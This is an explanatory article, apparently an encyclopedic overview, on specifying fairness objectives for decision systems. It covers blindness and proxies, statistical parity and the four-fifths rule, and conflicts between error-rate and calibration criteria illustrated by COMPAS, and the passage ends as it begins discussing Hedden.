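# Specifying fairness as an objective for AI: statistical parity, procedural fairness and judgements of outcomes

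## What a fairness objective is

Banks, employers, courts and hospitals make decisions about people using statistical predictions, such as who will repay a loan, who will return to court for trial, or which patients will need extra care. The field of algorithmic fairness studies when such decisions treat people and groups justly, and how to build systems that do. A fairness objective specifies what counts as fair in a form a machine can use. It may be a quantity an auditor measures, a limit the system must stay within, or a term in the function the system maximises. For example, a bank might require that its approval rates for men and women differ by no more than five percentage points.

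Writing down a fairness objective requires choosing among meanings that people don't usually separate in ordinary speech. Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019) traced the word through several disciplines in *This Thing Called Fairness*. Lawyers use it both for the correct application of procedures and for the allocation of resources or punishments, while quantitative fields have mostly treated fair allocation as a mathematical problem. COMPAS is a score that American judges use to gauge the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and the paper attributes part of the dispute over it to confusion about how each side was assessing fairness.

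### From inputs to decision

A lender, for example, knows some facts about each applicant, such as income and credit history. These are the inputs, *x*. The lender wants to predict whether the applicant will repay. This is the target, *y*, which equals 1 if the applicant will repay and 0 if not. A model uses the records of past borrowers to estimate the probability of repayment given the inputs, r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), and that estimate is the applicant's score. The lender picks a threshold *t* and approves everyone whose score is at least *t*.

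The right threshold depends on the stakes, not on the prediction. Suppose a lender earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. Approving someone with repayment probability *p* then earns p − 4(1 − p) on average, which is positive only above p = 0.8. A second lender that charges more interest, earning 2 units on a repaid loan and losing the same 4 on a default, breaks even at two thirds. The two could buy the same model and refuse different people. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, conclude that "fair" and "unfair" properly describe the whole decision system, not the prediction model, because only decisions change people's lives. A model can still give every decision-maker bad predictions.

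The flaw in the data is often in the target that a system is trained to predict. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, point out that tools for pretrial decisions measure crime by re-arrest, so a group that police arrest more readily will look more criminal in the data, whatever its members do. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* recounts a well-known medical case of the same problem, in which Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that picked out high-risk patients for extra help and used the cost of their past care as a proxy for their health needs. Black patients had cost less because they had faced barriers to getting care, so the algorithm underestimated their needs.

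Even a well-chosen target is only partly observed. The lender learns whether its borrowers repaid, but never whether the people it turned away would have, a problem statisticians call selective labels. Some choices are also made before any data is collected. Mitchell and colleagues note that a court whose options are release, bail and detention has already left out text-message reminders of court dates or help with transport. A mathematical criterion might show that the court spreads detention evenly across groups, but it would not show whether detention was an acceptable option.

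### A training programme with 90 places

An invented example helps define the remaining terms. A training programme has 90 places and 200 applicants, 100 each from groups A and B. A score places each applicant in either a high band, where 80% would complete the course, or a low band, where 20% would. These percentages are the same for both groups, but one group has more applicants in the high band than the other. The programme admits everyone in the high band, filling all 90 places.

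| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| High band | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Low band | 40 | 70 | 110 |
| Would complete if admitted | 56 | 38 | 94 |
| Admitted | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Expected completions | 48 | 24 | 72 |

A and B stand for a protected attribute, a trait such as race, sex or religion on which discrimination is forbidden or suspect. Which traits are protected depends on the law and local history, and looking at them one at a time can hide discrimination against people with a particular combination of traits. Mitchell and colleagues cite Kimberlé Crenshaw's analysis of lawsuits in which black women's claims of sex discrimination failed because white women had not suffered it, and their claims of race discrimination failed because black men had not.

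A group's base rate is the share of its members who actually have the predicted property, here the ability to complete the course. The base rate is (60 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.2) / 100, or 56%, for A and 38% for B. The selection rate is the share who receive the favourable decision, which is 60% in A and 30% in B.

A true positive is someone the programme admits who would complete it; there are 72. The other 18 people admitted are false positives. Among those refused, 22 would have completed (false negatives) and 88 would not (true negatives). The true positive rate is the share of would-be completers who get in, 72 out of 94 or about 77%, and the false positive rate is the share of non-completers who get in, 18 out of 106 or about 17%. In practice the programme would observe outcomes only for the 90 people it admitted. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by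 Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, notes that the vocabulary often causes confusion. Where a tool predicts default or reoffending, "positive" usually denotes the bad outcome, so a false positive harms the person instead of getting them a place, as it does here.

### Leaving the attribute out

Many people first think of a fair system as one that has no access to the protected attribute. Computer scientists call this fairness through unawareness, or blindness. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, use the legal term anti-classification, which a decision rule *d* satisfies if d(x) = d(x′) for any two people with the same unprotected inputs. Blindness addresses disparate treatment, which is treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. It does much less to prevent disparate impact, where a neutral rule disadvantages one group more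 than others.

The training programme already passes, since its rule refers to bands and never to groups, yet it admits group A at twice the rate of group B. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) observe in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* that if the target is associated with a protected attribute, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce the association, even if the attribute has been removed from the inputs.

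Permitted inputs that carry information about an excluded attribute are proxies for it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives a standard example in which a bank's data omit skin colour, but the model learns that people from one postal code tend to default. In a segregated city, postal code is a good predictor of ethnicity. Deleting the postal code as well may not help much, because many inputs can act as a proxy together. *Classification* uses the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which once had a slight correlation with being female in the United States. One such correlation is too weak to identify a person's gender, but the hundreds in a browsing history can together reveal it fairly reliably. A model trained without the attribute can therefore infer it from the other inputs and compute essentially the same function as a model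 trained with it. Sometimes people cannot even tell which part of the input carries the information. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* describes models that learned to predict patients' race from scans in which human experts know of no visible sign of it.

Anonymising a CV can leave enough information to infer the applicant's ethnicity. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) generated 100 anonymous CVs for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies stereotypical of four ethnic groups and two genders, making 4,000 variants with identical qualifications. The language models they tested inferred ethnicity almost perfectly, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) between 0.925 and 0.997. The languages listed on the CV were enough on their own. Across 18 models, CVs with Chinese male markers most often ranked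 first, and those with Indian or Malay markers tended to rank last, though the best and worst groups' win rates in head-to-head comparisons differed by only about 6.5 percentage points on average.

In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) then held the language line constant across 620 CVs. Nine models still inferred the applicant's background from the remaining prose about 76% of the time, but any common difference between the suitability scores they gave minority and Anglo candidates was less than 0.13 points out of 100. Chen and Xiao also showed that forcing a model to choose between two CVs can make it appear severely biased, and that this appearance disappears when the model may declare a tie. Tan and colleagues did allow ties, so this artefact does not explain their result. The two studies used different markers, jobs and models, and it would be rash to generalise from either.

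Weerts and colleagues distinguish proxy capacity, the extent to which an attribute such as skin colour could be reconstructed from an input, from proxy use, the extent to which the model's predictions depend on that input. A photograph of a face can reveal skin colour, but a system that processes faces does not necessarily use that information to anyone's disadvantage.

Capacity is the easier of the two to quantify. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), Sharma, a researcher at the lender Upstart, proposes measuring it by how far an input shifts the odds of group membership. In the training programme, 60% of A and 30% of B are in the high band, so learning that someone is in that band doubles the odds that they belong to A. Sharma would flag an input when this factor exceeds a threshold that is the same for every group. A fixed probability of membership would not work as the threshold,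 because the factor needed to reach it depends on the group's size. Reaching 95% takes a factor of 19 for a group that makes up half the population and about 614 for one that makes up 3%.

However, no such number is enough to decide whether an input should be removed. Sharma notes that credit scores differ between demographic groups, but that lenders have come to regard them as acceptable. The training programme's band is similar, since it is a weak proxy for the group but also the only thing that predicts completion. Without it, the programme would have to draw 90 names at random from 200 and could expect about 42 completions instead of 72.

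Blindness to a protected trait can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Women typically go on to commit fewer violent crimes than men with similar criminal histories, so a risk score that ignores sex overstates the risk women pose. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that this can encourage needlessly harsh decisions about women, and that Wisconsin and other places adopted gender-specific risk tools for this reason.

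### Process, distribution and consequences

If deleting a column does not make a system fair, the designer has to say what would. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, sort the common proposals by whether they refer to results. Those that don't include blindness, the requirement to treat similar people similarly, and a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, which is roughly how the United States allots its diversity visas. These proposals constrain the process, and someone could check them by reading the rule. Process covers more than the choice of inputs, though. According to the review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), some computer scientists define procedural fairness by inputs alone, whereas social scientists usually include matters such as whether decisions are consistent and whether anyone can revoke them.

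Most of the metrics in the technical literature concern how decisions are distributed, such as who gets a loan or a place. The simplest is statistical parity, which means equal selection rates across groups. Others compare the decisions with what people later did or would have done. An auditor cannot tell whether a rule meets such a criterion just by reading the rule, and also needs data on the people it applies to.

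This second kind of objective counts every approved loan as a 1, whether the loan pays for an education or ends in financial ruin. Card and Smith describe these criteria as specified in terms of outcomes, but "outcome fairness" would be a misleading name because the metric leaves out what happens to the borrower after approval. They object that the usual criteria consider only the people directly subject to the decision, only the immediate result, and only one chosen function of predictions and outcomes. The full consequences also include effects on families and neighbourhoods, and effects that appear years later.

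The same decision can affect people differently. Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, observe that rejecting a qualified applicant may do far more harm when the applicant comes from a disadvantaged group and has few alternatives. Decisions can also differ in degree. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) lists fines, sentence lengths and loan terms among the things that a yes-or-no classification leaves out. Two groups with the same loan approval rate might therefore pay very different interest rates.

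All this can vary in the training programme without changing any figure in the table. The bands might be based on a relevant test that applicants can retake, or on an interviewer's hunch that nobody can contest. The 110 people turned away might be able to take another course next month, or they might have no alternative.

Is it fair to admit the high band? The rule holds everyone to one standard, and no other way of filling the 90 places would yield more than 72 expected completions. But it gives an applicant from B half the chance of an applicant from A, and it turns away 14 people from B and 8 from A who would have finished the course. The programme can tell a rejected applicant from B that it treated her the same as everyone else in her band, but she may well reply that she was asking why so few people from her group are in the high band.

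## Statistical parity: equal selection rates

One way to answer that applicant is to change the rule so that it admits both groups at the same rate. Statistical parity, or demographic parity, is the requirement that

P(admitted | group A) = P(admitted | group B).

Exact equality is rare, so designers measure how far a system falls short of it. Some subtract one selection rate from the other, which gives 30 percentage points for the training programme. Others divide the lower rate by the higher, which gives 0.5. A gap can look small on one measure and large on the other. If an employer hires 2% of men and 1% of women, the difference is one percentage point but the ratio is 0.5. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) points out that the ratio also generally changes if one counts refusals instead of selections, so anyone using it must first decide which outcome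 is the favourable one. For example, if an employer hires 99% of men and 95% of women, the ratio of hiring rates is 0.96, but the employer rejects women five times as often as men.

Computer scientists were building classifiers to satisfy statistical parity by 2009, when Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy published *Building Classifiers with Independency Constraints*. According to Yeom and Tschantz's *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018), that paper and several later ones used the difference between groups' selection rates. The use of the ratio between those rates came from the four-fifths rule, an American hiring guideline.

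Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave a more general definition, which also covers decisions with many possible outcomes and decisions made partly by chance. It compares how often each group receives each outcome *a*, and allows a total discrepancy of at most ε:

½ Σₐ |P(a | group A) − P(a | group B)| ≤ ε.

With only two outcomes, the left-hand side is the difference in selection rates. Dwork and colleagues credit parity with one strength. When it holds exactly, a person's outcome gives no information about their group, so no proxy in the inputs, however well hidden, can have caused a gap in outcomes between the groups. Blindness does not guarantee this. But Dwork and colleagues defined parity mainly to show that it was not enough for fairness.

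### What parity costs and how little it demands

With 90 places, parity means 45 for each group. Moving 15 places from high-band applicants in A to low-band applicants in B achieves this with the smallest loss of expected completions. Each move replaces someone with an 80% chance of completing the course with someone who has a 20% chance, which lowers expected completions by 0.6. All 15 moves lower them by 9, from 72 to 63.

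The programme cannot do this without using group membership. Suppose it ignores the group and admits high-band applicants with probability *p* and low-band applicants with probability *q*. Its selection rates are then 0.6*p* + 0.4*q* in A and 0.3*p* + 0.7*q* in B, which are equal only when *p* = *q*. The only rule that satisfies parity without using group membership is therefore a lottery among all 200 applicants, which yields about 42 completions. If the programme uses group membership, it keeps 63 completions, but high-band applicants from A have a three-in-four chance of a place, while those from B are certain of one.

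Dwork and colleagues found the same dilemma in a more general setting. They define fairness as giving similar people similar chances, so two people's chances may differ by no more than the distance between them on an agreed measure of similarity. When two groups are far apart on that measure, also requiring parity leaves only trivial solutions, such as giving everyone the same chance.

Statistical parity fixes how many people are selected from each group, but not which people. Every row of this table except the first satisfies it.

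| Rule | Places, A and B | Completions, A | Completions, B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the high band | 60 and 30 | 48 | 24 | 72 |
| Best applicants from each group | 45 and 45 | 36 | 27 | 63 |
| Best from A, random from B | 45 and 45 | 36 | 17 | 53 |
| Best from A, low band only from B | 45 and 45 | 36 | 9 | 45 |
| Lottery | 45 and 45 | 25 | 17 | 42 |

Dwork and colleagues describe a motive for filling B's places entirely from its low band, which they call the self-fulfilling prophecy. Someone who wants to exclude B in future could admit its weakest applicants now and later cite their record, which here would be a completion rate of 20% against 80% for A. Selecting B's applicants at random requires no malice. Hardt, Price and Srebro, quoted in *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?* (Foulds and Pan, 2020), observe that it can arise naturally when a model has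 little or no training data on one group. Dwork and colleagues had also heard of firms whose auditors checked that they interviewed enough minority candidates, but checked less carefully whether the firms had invited the best ones.

Even the best rule that satisfies parity produces completion rates that could mislead an observer. Under the original rule, 80% of those admitted from each group would finish. If each group gets 45 places, 80% of those admitted from A would finish, but only 60% of those from B. An observer who did not know how the programme chose its students might conclude that people from B were less capable than equally qualified people from A.

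Dwork and colleagues also show how parity can fail through ignorance. Suppose one group steers its most talented students into engineering and the other steers them into finance. A firm that looks for talent among economics graduates can hire equally from both groups and still miss the best people in the first. Checking parity one attribute at a time can also miss the kind of combined discrimination that Crenshaw described. Foulds and Pan quote an example from Kearns and colleagues in which a classifier accepts only black men and white women. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, it accepts half of each race and half of each gender, but no black women. An auditor can catch this by checking combinations of attributes too, although each added attribute leaves fewer people in each combination.

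Dwork and colleagues propose ruling out token selection by keeping parity but adding conditions on who fills the places. Similar people in the same group must have similar chances, and each member of one group must be treated like the members of the other group who resemble them most. Strong applicants from B would then be treated like strong applicants from A, so nobody could fill B's places with its weakest applicants.

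A perfect predictor fails statistical parity whenever base rates differ, even though a lottery passes. If the programme knew exactly who would finish, it could fill all 90 places with finishers. Only 38 of them could come from B, so at least 52 would come from A. To admit equal numbers from each group, the programme would have to accept at least 7 people from B who were certain to drop out and refuse 11 from A who were certain to finish.

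Yeom and Tschantz prove a general limit on accuracy under statistical parity, which is easy to see in this case. If a model predicts completion for the same share *s* of each group, it must be wrong about at least |0.56 − s| of A and |s − 0.38| of B, because the true shares are 56% and 38%. These errors add up to at least 0.18 whatever *s* is, so the model's accuracy, averaged over the two groups, cannot exceed 91%. A perfect predictor does satisfy criteria that compare error rates, such as equalized odds, which is part of their appeal.

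### Biased measurements

Anyone arguing for parity therefore has to explain why a difference in base rates should not count. The most common explanation is that the difference isn't real. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish the quality a decision-maker cares about (the "construct") from what the decision-maker can observe. A college may want students with grit, for example, but have only a survey in which applicants describe their own perseverance. The paper sets out two "worldviews" about how the construct relates to the observations. Under "what you see is what you get", the observations closely match the construct. Under "we're all equal", the groups are alike in the construct, so a gap in the data must come from how people are measured.

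The argument for statistical parity is based on the assumption that the groups are equally able and that the records show a gap between them only because the records are biased. If decisions should follow ability, the decision-maker should therefore select from both groups at equal rates.

Some records are biased. Foulds and Pan recount how St George's, a British medical school, developed a program around 1980 to screen applicants and adjusted it until its scores correlated more than 90% with those of the human selection panel. The program reproduced the panel's bias, giving women and members of racial minorities a lower chance of an interview. It was accurate only in that it agreed with the panel. The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends statistical parity for cases like this, where the label is untrustworthy.

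Yeom and Tschantz say that a model amplifies disparity when the gap between groups in its decisions is larger than the gap in the construct. This favours parity when the groups are equal in the construct, because any gap in decisions is then amplification, and a perfect predictor of the construct would satisfy parity.

Parity may reduce the number of people who finish even when the predictor is imperfect. Suppose the programme's test wrongly put 30 strong applicants from B into the low band, so the two groups are in fact identical. Parity takes the right number from each group, but the programme can't tell which 30 of B's 70 low-band applicants it has misjudged. If it draws 15 of the 70 at random, about 7 will finish, whereas 12 of the 15 high-band applicants they displaced would have finished. A better test would help those 30 people more reliably than a quota.

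The weakest premise is that the groups are equal. Showing that a measurement is biased doesn't show that bias explains the whole gap, and if it explains only half, equal selection rates will overcorrect. Yeom and Tschantz think neither worldview is likely to be true in practice, and propose a family of intermediate ones with a parameter for how biased the data are. Someone still has to choose the parameter, usually without being able to observe the construct.

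Reuben Binns argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) that a disagreement over the worldviews underlies the conflict writers often see between parity and the principle of treating similar individuals similarly. A person who believes that life has made it harder for B to score well can demand equal rates for groups, or can count a score of 60 in B as similar to a score of 70 in A. Both approaches depend on the belief about B, which needs evidence from outside the metric.

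### Past injustice

Suppose instead that the score is right, and fewer applicants from B would finish the course today. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, point out that "we're all equal" can refer either to people's present abilities or to the potential they were born with. They call what comes between the two life's bias, which includes differences in schooling, parental income and connections. In their hiring example, members of one group have less money, so they are more likely to take odd jobs while others can afford unpaid internships, and as a result they have weaker qualifications.

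The argument for parity here is that the groups began with equal potential, that injustice produced the present gap, and that people should not lose out because of things they are not responsible for. Foulds and Pan illustrate it with an image from a 1965 speech by President Lyndon Johnson. A shackled runner has covered ten yards of a race while his rival has run fifty. If the judges only remove the shackles, he is still forty yards behind.

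Some inequalities that arise after birth may not be unjust. Hertweck and colleagues mention the view that parents do nothing unjust by reading bedtime stories to their children, even if the habit is more common in some cultures and raises test scores there. They also argue, using an invented medical case, that even an undisputed injustice does not imply that parity is required.

In one hypothetical case, two groups have the same innate risk of a painful, life-shortening congenital disorder. Discrimination has left one group poor and living near chemical factories, where pollution makes the disorder more common. A therapy before birth cures the disorder but causes a migraine about once a month, and a test predicts perfectly which babies need it. The poorer group will receive the therapy more often, which violates statistical parity. To equalise the rates, doctors would have to withhold the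 therapy from babies who need it or give it, and the migraines it causes, to babies who don't, and nobody in either group has a reason to want that.

One might object that the example is unfairly chosen, because the therapy harms those who don't need it. Hertweck and colleagues reply that many of the goods in this debate are similar, since a university place can harm a student who is not ready for it. Whether this applies to the training programme depends on how much dropping out harms people. Of the 15 extra people that parity brings in from B, 12 would be expected not to finish. If they waste only a few weeks, the argument from injustice is weakened only a little, but if they are left with a large debt, parity is a doubtful form of redress.

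Parity between A and B also does nothing for a disadvantaged member of A, who may be one of the 15 who lose their places. Foulds and Pan report the complaint of runners who were only ten or twenty yards behind, such as the children of the white working class, and who asked why nobody moved them forward.

### Equal shares

Parity can also make sense when nobody has mismeasured or wronged anyone. Hertweck and colleagues imagine rescue drones after a flood. One group lives mostly in a dense city and the other in scattered suburbs, only because each mildly prefers its own company. A drone sent to the city is more likely to save someone, so a system that maximises lives saved makes a city-dweller perhaps ten times as likely to be rescued. Hertweck and colleagues argue that everyone deserves rescue equally, wherever they live, so the two groups should have the same chance of being rescued.

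One objection to equal rescue rates is that more people would drown. Hertweck and colleagues accept that the number of lives saved matters too, and settle for a compromise between efficiency and equal prospects. Parity between groups also fails to satisfy their premise, which concerns individuals. If each person has an equal claim, each should have an equal chance, but the system could equalise the two rates by rescuing only the suburban residents who are easiest to reach, leaving the rest with no chance. A weighted lottery would fit the premise better.

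The argument is also limited to goods that people have a claim to regardless of what they will do with them. Rescue is plausibly such a good, but a place on a course is less clearly one. Parity is easier to defend where there is no question of merit. Foulds and Pan describe a career-advice system, trained on social media data, that disproportionately recommended computer science and management to boys, and nursing, customer service and homemaking to girls. There was no base rate of "deserving" a recommendation to explain the gap, and Foulds and Pan used a parity-based method to reduce it.

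### The defence of parity metrics

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote *Fairness Through Awareness*, said in a blog post that any paper adopting parity as a general measure of fairness is "fundamentally flawed". Foulds and Pan reply that most of the objections show only that parity is insufficient, which is true of every metric. A designer who doesn't want token selection can look at whom the system selects and refuse to deploy it. They say that losing accuracy is partly the aim, because a model that accurately reproduces unjust data is predicting the wrong thing.

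A designer can also narrow the gap in selection rates without closing it. Foulds and Pan usually look for the fairest model that keeps 95% of the original's performance. If the training programme applied that standard to completions, it could make up to six swaps. Six swaps would leave 54 places in A and 36 in B, with 68.4 expected completions, and raise the ratio of selection rates from 0.5 to 0.67.

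One argument for equalizing selection rates applies when nobody knows whether a gap between groups is just. Removing a just gap harms the better-off group, while leaving an unjust one harms the worse-off group, which usually has fewer resources to absorb the harm. By this argument, if the gap is equally likely to be just or unjust, it is better to remove it.

This argument treats a group as though it could spread a loss among its members, but the loss falls on particular people, who may not be well off. It also leaves out the completions lost through the swaps. Foulds and Pan do restrict the argument to cases where there is reason to suspect injustice, there is no evidence of a legitimate cause, and little accuracy would be lost. An employer that relies on interviewers' impressions might well meet those conditions, but the training programme probably would not if its score is as reliable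 as the table assumes.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for the ratio, 0.8, comes from American employment law. Under the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. An employer with the training programme's figures would fall below this threshold. It could reach four-fifths by moving ten places between the groups, to 50 and 40, but six fewer people would complete the programme. The programme with perfect foresight would also fall short, since 38 is 73% of 52.

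Watkins and Chen trace the rule to guidance that California issued in 1972. They found no official reason for the figure of 80%, but according to one account of the drafting, it was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. The drafters wanted a statistical test but needed something simpler, because the staff who would enforce the guidance could not be expected to run one. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the federal law against discrimination at work, had a similar problem. It faced up to 80,000 investigations a year in the late 1970s and had to decide which to pursue. The official answers to questions about the Guidelines state that the rule is a practical way to direct the agencies' attention to serious discrepancies and is "not intended as a legal definition".

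A low ratio was meant to start an inquiry. To win in court, a plaintiff must compare the right populations, use a suitable statistical test and show that a particular practice caused the gap. The employer can then argue that the practice is a business necessity. Courts give more weight to statistical significance than to the four-fifths rule, which ignores sample size. An employer that hires 4 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women fails the rule, with a ratio of 0.75, because of a difference of one hire. An employer that hires 50% of 10,000 men and 42% of 10,000 women passes with a ratio of 0.84, although chance would almost never produce so large a gap. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, call the rule a crude test that will often flag too much or too little. Watkins and Chen cite a federal case in which satisfying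 the rule was not enough to defeat a claim.

In 2015, Feldman and colleagues turned the rule into a metric for machine learning. They said that a set of decisions has "disparate impact" if the ratio is 0.8 or less. According to Watkins and Chen, this turned evidence that an agency would generally take seriously into a definition, and extended a rule for certain employment decisions to any decision. The comparison also moved from the group with the highest rate to the majority group. Suppose an employer selects 40% of the majority, 60% of one minority and 35% of another. Under the Guidelines, the 35% rate is compared with 60%, which gives a ratio of 0.58. Under the metric, it is compared with 40%, which gives 0.875, so the decisions don't count as having disparate impact.

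Software then spread the metric. Watkins and Chen surveyed seven fairness tools in February 2022 and found that six suggested an 80% threshold, including IBM's AI Fairness 360, which had been downloaded more than 175,000 times. The documentation for another, Aequitas, applied the threshold to other measures, such as false positive rates, and stated that any disparity between 0.8 and 1.25 "will be deemed fair". Two of the tools were for finance, although American fair lending regulations don't mention the four-fifths rule. Microsoft's Fairlearn offered no threshold, but Watkins and Chen found a data scientist who borrowed the 80% from AI Fairness 360 instead. The usage persists in research. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) still lists "disparate impact" as a ratio with 0.8 written into the formula.

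Raghavan and Kim also warn that using such a test as an objective while building a system gives developers an incentive to game it. The training programme, for instance, could achieve perfect parity without admitting any more people from B. If it discouraged 50 of B's low-band applicants from applying, the 30 people admitted from B would come from a pool of 50, and B's selection rate would be 60%, the same as A's.

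## Error rates and calibration: why the criteria conflict and whether fairness requires any of them

Statistical parity does not depend on whether the people who get places would complete the course. Several other criteria compare decisions with that outcome, which can be done in two ways. An auditor can ask what share of the people who would complete the course got in, or what share of the people who got in would complete it.

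Equalized odds starts from the outcome. It requires the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in every group:

P(admitted | would complete, A) = P(admitted | would complete, B)

P(admitted | would not complete, A) = P(admitted | would not complete, B).

Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced the name in 2016, and called the first equation on its own "equal opportunity".

Predictive parity starts from the decision. It requires that the people admitted from each group be equally likely to complete the course:

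P(would complete | admitted, A) = P(would complete | admitted, B).

Statisticians call this probability the precision or the positive predictive value (PPV). Calibration within groups is a similar requirement on the score itself. In every group, and for every value of *x*, a share *x* of the people with a score of *x* must have the predicted property.

The training programme's two bands amount to scores of 0.8 and 0.2.

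| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 48 of 56, or 86% | 24 of 38, or 63% |
| False positive rate | 12 of 44, or 27% | 6 of 62, or 10% |
| Precision | 48 of 60, or 80% | 24 of 30, or 80% |
| Completion rate at a score of 0.8 | 80% | 80% |
| Completion rate at a score of 0.2 | 20% | 20% |

The programme therefore satisfies predictive parity and calibration but fails equalized odds. It refuses 37% of the people in group B who would have completed it, but only 14% of those in group A. Group A also has the higher false positive rate, which is an advantage here.

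### Why the criteria conflict

One might hope to adjust the programme until it met all of these criteria, but simple arithmetic rules that out. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, and count its false positives in two ways. By the definition of the false positive rate (FPR), there are FPR × (1 − p) × N of them. The group also has TPR × p × N true positives, where TPR is the true positive rate, and for each true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Setting the two counts equal and dividing by (1 − p) × N gives

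FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this identity to explain the dispute over COMPAS. In the training programme, the identity gives (56/44) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.857 = 0.27 for group A and (38/62) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.632 = 0.10 for group B. Both values match the table.

If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate, their false positive rates are proportional to p/(1 − p), the odds of having the property. These odds are 1.27 in A and 0.61 in B, so A's false positive rate would have to be about twice B's. Predictive parity and equalized odds are therefore incompatible when base rates differ, except in special cases such as a rule that produces no false positives.

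The programme could choose equalized odds instead. With 90 places, it would do best to admit 48 high-band applicants and 1 low-band applicant from A, and 30 high-band and 11 low-band applicants from B. The true positive rate is about 69% in both groups and the false positive rate about 24%. But precision is 79% in A and 64% in B, and expected completions fall from 72 to 65. The programme also refuses twelve high-band applicants from A, and it admits the low-band applicant from A only to keep that group's false positive rate equal to B's.

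Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They consider calibration within groups together with two "balance" conditions, which extend equalized odds from decisions to scores. One condition requires people who have the predicted property to have the same average score in each group, and the other requires the same for people who lack it. In the training programme, people who would complete it average 0.71 in A and 0.58 in B, and the others average 0.36 and 0.26, so both balance conditions fail.

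The proof takes only a few lines. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate *p*. Let *u* be the average score of those who have the property and *v* the average score of those who lack it. Then pu + (1 − p)v = p, which rearranges to

v = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − u).

Balance requires *u* and *v* to be the same in both groups. But if p/(1 − p) differs between the groups, the equation can hold in both only when u = 1 and v = 0, which means the score predicts perfectly. The three conditions can therefore hold together only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that all three can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The proof does not depend on how the scores were produced, so it also applies to scores from a panel of human experts.

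When base rates are equal, all three conditions can be satisfied, for example by giving everyone the base rate as their score, but a more informative score may still violate some of them.

### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Its journalists had compared defendants' scores in Broward County, Florida, with whether the police arrested them again within two years. They treated a score above 4, on a scale of 1 to 10, as a prediction of reoffending. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, found that such predictions were right about equally often for the two races, 63% of the time for black defendants and 59% for white defendants, but that the errors differed. Among defendants the police did not arrest again, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants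 had scores above 4. Among those the police did arrest again, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had scores of 4 or lower.

Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Flores and colleagues, who also defended it, showed that it was roughly calibrated, since black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at about the same rate. Both sides' figures were correct, but ProPublica had calculated the proportion of non-reoffenders whom COMPAS flagged, while Northpointe had calculated the proportion of flagged defendants who reoffended.

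Chouldechova points out that the base rates in the data were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Putting these into her identity, with precisions of 63% and 59% and true positive rates of 72% and 52%, gives false positive rates of 44% and 23%, almost exactly what ProPublica found. Even if COMPAS had had the same precision and true positive rate for both races, the difference in base rates would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

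Some critics objected to the cutoff score of 4 and preferred 7, but Chouldechova found large gaps in error rates at 7 too. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had made a more serious mistake with the cutoff for the dates on which defendants were scored. Correcting it lowered the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. This changed the predictive values but hardly affected the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding still held.

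The identity explains why false positive rates differ, but the difference still harms people in the group with the higher rate, even if the score satisfies predictive parity. Chouldechova imagines a court that gives a short sentence to everyone with a low score and a long one to everyone with a high score. Among people who will not reoffend, the difference between the two races' average sentences equals the difference between the long and short sentences multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a high score adds ten months, ProPublica's rates imply that black defendants who would not have reoffended serve 4.5 extra months on average, and white ones 2.3.

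### Hedden's coins

If fairness required all the criteria, the theorems would mean that a fair predictor is usually impossible. The philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) considers eleven criteria in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* and uses one example to argue that ten of them are not necessary for fairness.

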